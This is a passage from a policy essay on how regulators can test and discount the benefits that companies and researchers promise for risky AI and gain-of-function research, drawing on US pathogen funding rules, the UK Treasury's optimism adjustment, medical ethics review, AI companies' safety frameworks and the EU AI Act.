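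The choice of comparison matters just as much for the photograph software. Six of the eight main uses that OpenAI and Meta promised for their language models became widespread, which suggests a 75% chance of wide use. None of the seven main uses promised for face synthesis did, which suggests no chance, and only one of the 101 medical promises did. With the other fractions unchanged, the expected benefit is $15 million if the regulators use the record of language models, and close to zero if they use either of the others. The company will prefer the comparison with language models, and its critics will prefer one of the other two.

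Face synthesis is the closest match, but seven cases are far too few to prove that the next promise will fail. BeerAdvocate's method adds imaginary cases to each group. If about 10% of all promised uses of software become widespread (an invented figure), adding ten cases with that success rate makes the chance of wide use 7 in 18, or 39%, based on language models, and 1 in 17, or 6%, based on face synthesis. The expected benefits are then $7.8 million and $1.2 million. Both are below the expected harm, so in this case the regulators don't need to decide which group to use.

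The company could reply that 10% is too low, but it would need a figure above 30% to win, even using language models. The number of imaginary cases is also open to dispute. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used more than ten, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. Regulators should therefore choose the group and the number before they see the company's claim, and report whether other reasonable choices would change the decision.

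### Objections to discounting

Karnofsky himself distrusted calculations like these. He thought people often judge better by intuition, because a formula leaves out most of what they know. Amodei, commenting on the post, agreed that explicit calculations often mislead because they are too hard to do well. Their warning is fair for a private donation, but a regulator's decision affects people who cannot examine the regulator's intuition. Those people can examine a calculation, and they can use the break-even table to see which guess would have to be wrong to change the result.

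Supporters of open-ended research object that discounting stated benefits leaves out the benefits nobody promised. Regulators could add an allowance for these, but only for the extra surprises, good and bad, that they expect from a risky project compared with a safe one.

The chance to discover such benefits has value, but discovering them often doesn't require a full release. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of bringing $80 million in benefits and otherwise brings none, and its expected harm is $10 million either way. Releasing the software to everyone loses $2 million on average. Now suppose a small trial would cause $1 million of harm and show which case is true. Regulators could then approve the release only if the trial succeeded, for an average gain of 0.1 × (80 − 10) − 1 = $6 million. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, point out that small tests can be enough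 to detect rare, very large successes. A small trial cannot reveal every surprise, since some uses appear only when millions of people have a tool. But it leaves the option of deciding against a full release, which a company cannot undo once it has published its software for anyone to copy.

Claims of harm must pass the same test as claims of benefit. The regulators discounted only the benefit because the $10 million was an expected harm, which they had already adjusted for its likelihood. If a campaign group had announced the $10 million and the regulators had applied the same three fractions to it, the expected harm would have been $0.6 million, and even the $6 million benefit would have outweighed it. Claims of harm can be unreliable too. Karnofsky's stranger was making a threat, campaigners have interests of their own, and predictions of harm can fail, as with the deepfake videos that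 were supposed to decide elections in 2024.

But the right fractions for harm may be quite different. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers usually need less coordination than defenders. Thousands of customers have to adopt dubbing software before it does much good, but one competent fraudster can use it to steal millions. The chance of wide use may therefore be a poor guide to the chance of serious harm. The paper argues from examples and does not measure the difference, so it gives a reason to estimate the fractions for harm separately, but not to assume they are always higher.

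A delay usually loses only the benefit that would have come during it, but companies often talk about the lives or money lost to caution as if the whole benefit were lost. Suppose a release would bring $12 million of benefit and $10 million of harm a year for ten years, a net gain of $20 million. If regulators delay it by two years and the company uses the time to add safeguards that halve the harm, the remaining eight years bring a net gain of $56 million. If the company makes no improvements, the net gain is only $16 million, so the delay is worthwhile only if the company uses it to make improvements. A two-year delay can also lose most of a benefit that is needed only for a short time. Doctors who had waited two years to give baricitinib to COVID-19 patients would have missed the worst of the pandemic.

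Expected values also treat reversible and irreversible harm alike. Suppose one release would cause about $10 million of card fraud a year, which banks can refund. Another has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 billion of harm, counting deaths. The expected harm is the same, but the regulators can watch the fraud and withdraw the software if it gets worse, while the first clear evidence about the second release might be the disaster itself. They could reasonably require the benefit to be at least twice any expected irreversible harm, so a benefit of $12 million would no longer be enough. That multiplier is a moral judgement, and they should say so. Lost benefits can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment.

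The hardest objection is that the people who gain may not be the people who are harmed. The $12 million could be a dollar saved by each of 12 million viewers, while the $10 million falls on a few hundred people whose classmates use the software to make sexual videos of them. Economists often count a project as worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. But compensation that is never paid does not help the victims, and many of them would not consider money adequate anyway. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far the other way, because almost any new technology harms somebody. The regulators should therefore report who gains and who is harmed alongside the totals, and give more weight to severe harms that the victims could not avoid.

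## Rules that make decision-makers test stated benefits

Regulators who want to discount a promised benefit need figures, and often only the people asking for approval have them. A rule can ease this problem by stating what those people must show before a benefit counts. Governments already have such requirements, in very different forms, for virus researchers, builders and doctors, but they require much less of AI companies.

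### Altered flu viruses and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new or stronger ability. Its defenders promised the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and decide which vaccines to prepare. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

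In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some of this work. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air, according to a draft report by the government's biosecurity advisers (NSABB, 2016). Researchers could still test natural viruses, and the government asked those with covered projects already under way to pause voluntarily.

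The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016), who led the eight-month study, summarised it in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team collected the arguments on both sides, contacted the people who made them, and interviewed researchers and specialists in vaccines and surveillance. It counted a benefit as unique only if no other method could deliver it. These are the main findings for flu.

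| Promised benefit | Change to the virus | Gryphon's finding on the benefit | Effect of the change on accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vaccine, available sooner | Grows better in eggs or cells | Unique, at least in the near term | Small, unless the virus grows better than anyone needs |
| Approval of new antiviral drugs | Resists a drug in development | Unique | Worse outbreaks, but only in rich countries with stocks of the drug |
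| Advice on which existing drugs to use | Resists those drugs | Other methods can also provide it | Worse outbreaks, but only in rich countries with stocks of the drug |
| Choosing which animal viruses to prepare for | Infects, spreads or harms more | Useful, but other data contribute more | Large, if bird flu becomes able to spread between people |
| Better seasonal vaccines | Evades existing immunity | Possible | Outbreaks become likelier and larger |

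The best-supported benefit was vaccine production. Manufacturers grow most flu vaccine in hens' eggs, so a strain that grows poorly delays the vaccine and reduces the supply. But the ferret experiments were mainly meant to help with surveillance, where Gryphon found altered viruses most useful when a new strain first appears. Citing vaccine production in defence of the ferret experiments credits them with a benefit that comes from safer work.

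NSABB's working group praised Gryphon's study but wished it had quantified the benefits. Gryphon gave no firm absolute risks either, because there was too little data on how often laboratory accidents happen. It mostly estimated how much riskier an altered virus was than a natural one, and the result depended on which natural virus it chose. For pandemic flu, it first chose the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that most alterations seem minor by comparison. These gaps meant nobody could calculate whether the benefits exceeded the risks.

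Other people estimated the absolute risk, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a year's work in one laboratory would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years.

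Lipsitch and his colleague Alison Galvani also argued that safer methods would serve better, such as studying single viral proteins, comparing the genes of natural strains, or working on vaccines that protect against many strains at once. They doubted the surveillance benefit because a mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another, and many countries test few animals. Defenders answered that only experiments with a complete virus can show whether a set of mutations lets it spread. Gryphon's findings suggest that the surveillance benefit was real but smaller than the defenders claimed.

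### From case-by-case review to a ban

NSABB voted unanimously in May 2016 to finalise its recommendations. CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in* reports that these included a review process for worrying studies and a new board to examine policies in public, though not individual experiments.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 under new review rules. Reviewers had to find that a project's potential benefits justified its risks and that no "feasible, equally efficacious" safer method could answer the same question. But the rules exempted vaccine production, and the funding agency decided which projects to refer for review. By early 2023 the reviewers had examined only three projects.

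New rules in May 2024 widened the reviews, though by less than officials had first proposed (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order that called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It gave officials 120 days to replace the rules, but they took more than 14 months.

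In the meantime, NIH suspended projects without weighing their benefits. Its staff listed projects that might fit the order's definition, then removed those they judged did not. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's deputy director overruled them and had the full list paused. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended grants, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics.

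In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published the replacement policy. It bans funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting drugs, if the work could seriously harm society. A project that might have such a result can go ahead only after an independent board reviews it. The researcher and a committee at the researcher's institution write the risk-benefit assessment, and the board should make a recommendation within 90 days.

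NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. That is an improvement, but applicants still write the case for the benefit of their research. The policy sets no standard of evidence for that case and does not require a comparison with safer methods, though the board could add both when it writes its criteria. Institutions must check at least once a year that researchers are following their safety plans, but no one has to check whether the research led to the promised drug or vaccine.

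The ban itself mentions benefits only in a footnote, under which a project's contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm. Drug resistance is one of the seven banned outcomes, but Gryphon found experiments on resistance uniquely important for getting new drugs approved. New antiviral drugs may therefore depend on how the board interprets the footnote.

Both sides have criticised the resulting policy. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, had argued in 2025 that the paused research was already highly scrutinised. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, called for investment in safe facilities and training instead of bans, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls, said the policy's effects could "range from too permissive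 to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, adds that 40 projects remain suspended, including some antibody projects that do not use pathogens directly.

### A default adjustment for optimism

Guidance first issued in 2003 with the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public spending, tells planners to correct their estimates for optimism, starting from set percentages. These come from a 2002 study by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, which compared early estimates for 50 large public projects with the actual outcomes. The firm calculated each project's cost overrun as a percentage of its estimated cost, then averaged the results by type of project.

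The starting adjustment is 51% for an unusual building, such as a specialist hospital, so planners who expect to spend £100 million must first assume £151 million. For equipment and software development, it is 200%. Planners can lower the adjustment by showing that they have dealt with particular causes of past overruns. If those causes account for a third of the usual overrun, a 51% adjustment falls to 34%.

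This sensibly puts the burden of proof on planners, who have to produce evidence if they want a smaller correction. Nobody has to show that a particular planner is biased. But the 50 projects are spread over several types, so some of the percentages must be based on very few cases.

The Treasury's percentages cover costs and delays but not benefits, because the study had too little information about benefits. Planners without better evidence of benefits have to do a break-even calculation like the one for the photograph software. Nobody has done the follow-up study needed to set a default discount for AI benefits.

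### Medical studies, one procedure at a time

Committees that approve medical research on people ask whether each benefit comes from the study. American regulations require them to exclude the risks and benefits of any treatment that participants would have received anyway.

Many ethicists also want committees to judge each procedure separately, a method known as component analysis. Suppose a trial of a cancer drug includes a spinal tap done only for research. The drug may help the patient, so the committee compares it with existing treatment. The spinal tap cannot help the patient, so only the knowledge gained can justify it, and its risk must be as low as possible. If the committee judged the trial as a whole, it could use the drug's possible benefit to justify the risk of the spinal tap. Component analysis prevents this, though critics object that the line between treatment and research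 is not always clear.

The same separation would be useful for AI because it would stop a company from citing the benefits of a product like Microsoft's Copilot Portraits to justify software that animates any stranger's photograph.

However, ethics committees are not a ready-made solution for dual use. Under the same American regulations, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Kaffee and colleagues note a similar gap in reviews of language research, which focus more on participants than on society.

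### The AI companies' own frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how dangerous a model may become before they add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the release of a model with high-risk abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptably low. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise called for stronger safeguards as models' abilities grew, and in February 2026 the company moved to regular risk reports.

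None of these three 2025 versions set out a procedure for subtracting benefits from risks. Meta was more open to the idea in its February 2025 framework, where it wrote of "considering both benefits and risks" in its decisions. But it described the threats in far more detail than the benefits, and its own senior managers judged both.

Leaving benefits out prevents a company from excusing a dangerous release by promising to cure cancer. But it also means nobody has to provide evidence for the benefits. Hopes of large benefits can still influence staff informally, for example when they decide how much risk is acceptable.

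OpenAI and Anthropic did allow for one kind of counterfactual argument in 2025. Each said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, because its own model would then add little risk. By the same reasoning, its model would also add less benefit, as with Face2Face.

### Police cameras under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does let named benefits override a ban. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

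- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes

A country must first pass a law that permits such use. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, which can grant it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The police must consider how serious and how likely the harm would be without the cameras, and limit the search in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

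These limits address what happened with Delhi's missing-children software. Under the Act, a search for one missing child would not authorise live screening of a political rally, and screening people for attending a rally is not a permitted purpose.

The evidence concerns the individual case, though, and nobody has to show that cameras are generally good at finding missing people. Annual reports to the European Commission must include the number of authorisation decisions and their results, but the Act does not expressly require a count of the people found. Adding that count would take little effort and would show whether the most sympathetic exception is helping to find anyone.

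### Requirements for AI benefit claims

Funders and regulators could borrow from these procedures. They could start by requiring every benefit claim to have a date, a measure and a named beneficiary, so that people can later check whether it came true. For example, the makers of lip-reading software might promise that by the end of 2028, 500 deaf customers a month will use it on phone calls and understand more than they do with captions, rather than promising "new and exciting applications".

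Rules should measure a stated benefit by its effect on people. Wilder and Zhou, who work on AI for public services, complain in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) that their field often treats putting a system into use as the "finish line". They say this encourages researchers to hand over a model without finding out whether it helped. Anthropic promised to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days, but it did not promise a result.

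This requirement may lead researchers to promise only what is easy to measure, and those doing early work may not know who will use it. Researchers should therefore be free to claim no benefit. A funder could still support a safe project for the knowledge alone, but would have little reason to support a risky one.

Claimants could also have to compare their method with a safer one. Wilder and Zhou recommend testing complex models against very simple ones, such as a prediction from a single variable, which sometimes does about as well. The wording of such a rule matters. Suppose a risky method would bring $100 million of benefit and $50 million of harm, while a safer one would bring $90 million and $5 million. A rule like the 2017 test for viruses, which looks for an equally effective alternative, could let the risky method through because the safer one is slightly less effective. Yet choosing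 the risky method would add only $10 million of benefit and $45 million of harm. Reviewers should weigh the added benefit against the added harm. The comparison takes time and money, and claimants have a reason to make the alternative look bad, so somebody else should run it where possible.

A stronger measure is to let approval for research expire unless it produces the promised results. American drug regulators do something similar when they approve a drug on early evidence and require a further trial. In 2011 they approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way. The later trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Automatic expiry would avoid such delays because the company would have to apply again.

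This could work for police cameras or a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for a model that anyone has been able to download. It would also end some useful projects too soon because, as Wilder and Zhou point out, whether an organisation adopts a system depends partly on luck and on the priorities of a few managers. An extension for projects with partial results would help, but every applicant would ask for one.

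The last possibility is an independent review some years later. Reviewing every claim would be expensive, but sampling them would be cheaper. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, a board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work raises none of the concerns the policy covers. A funder could similarly check a random 5% of benefit claims after five years. A laboratory that had made 20 claims would have a 64% chance of at least one audit. Reviewers would need access to confidential records, and they should not depend on the laboratory or its competitors for work.

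All of these requirements produce paperwork, and people who fill in many forms learn which answers cause no trouble. The NeurIPS impact statements, which were short and written late, are one example. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey of language researchers and practitioners, 77% considered dual use important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. The survey had 48 complete responses, probably from people more interested in the subject than most. Respondents thought less about misuse after submitting a paper, and an audit at that stage would make them consider it again.

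Kaffee and colleagues propose a short checklist, which would be cheap and might prompt some people to think. It would make promises more reliable only if somebody compared the answers with the results. Funders could limit the burden by asking for detailed claims only from projects with serious risks, and spend the money saved on audits. Deciding which projects those are would still take judgement, as the tuberculosis researchers found when NIH put their work on the list.
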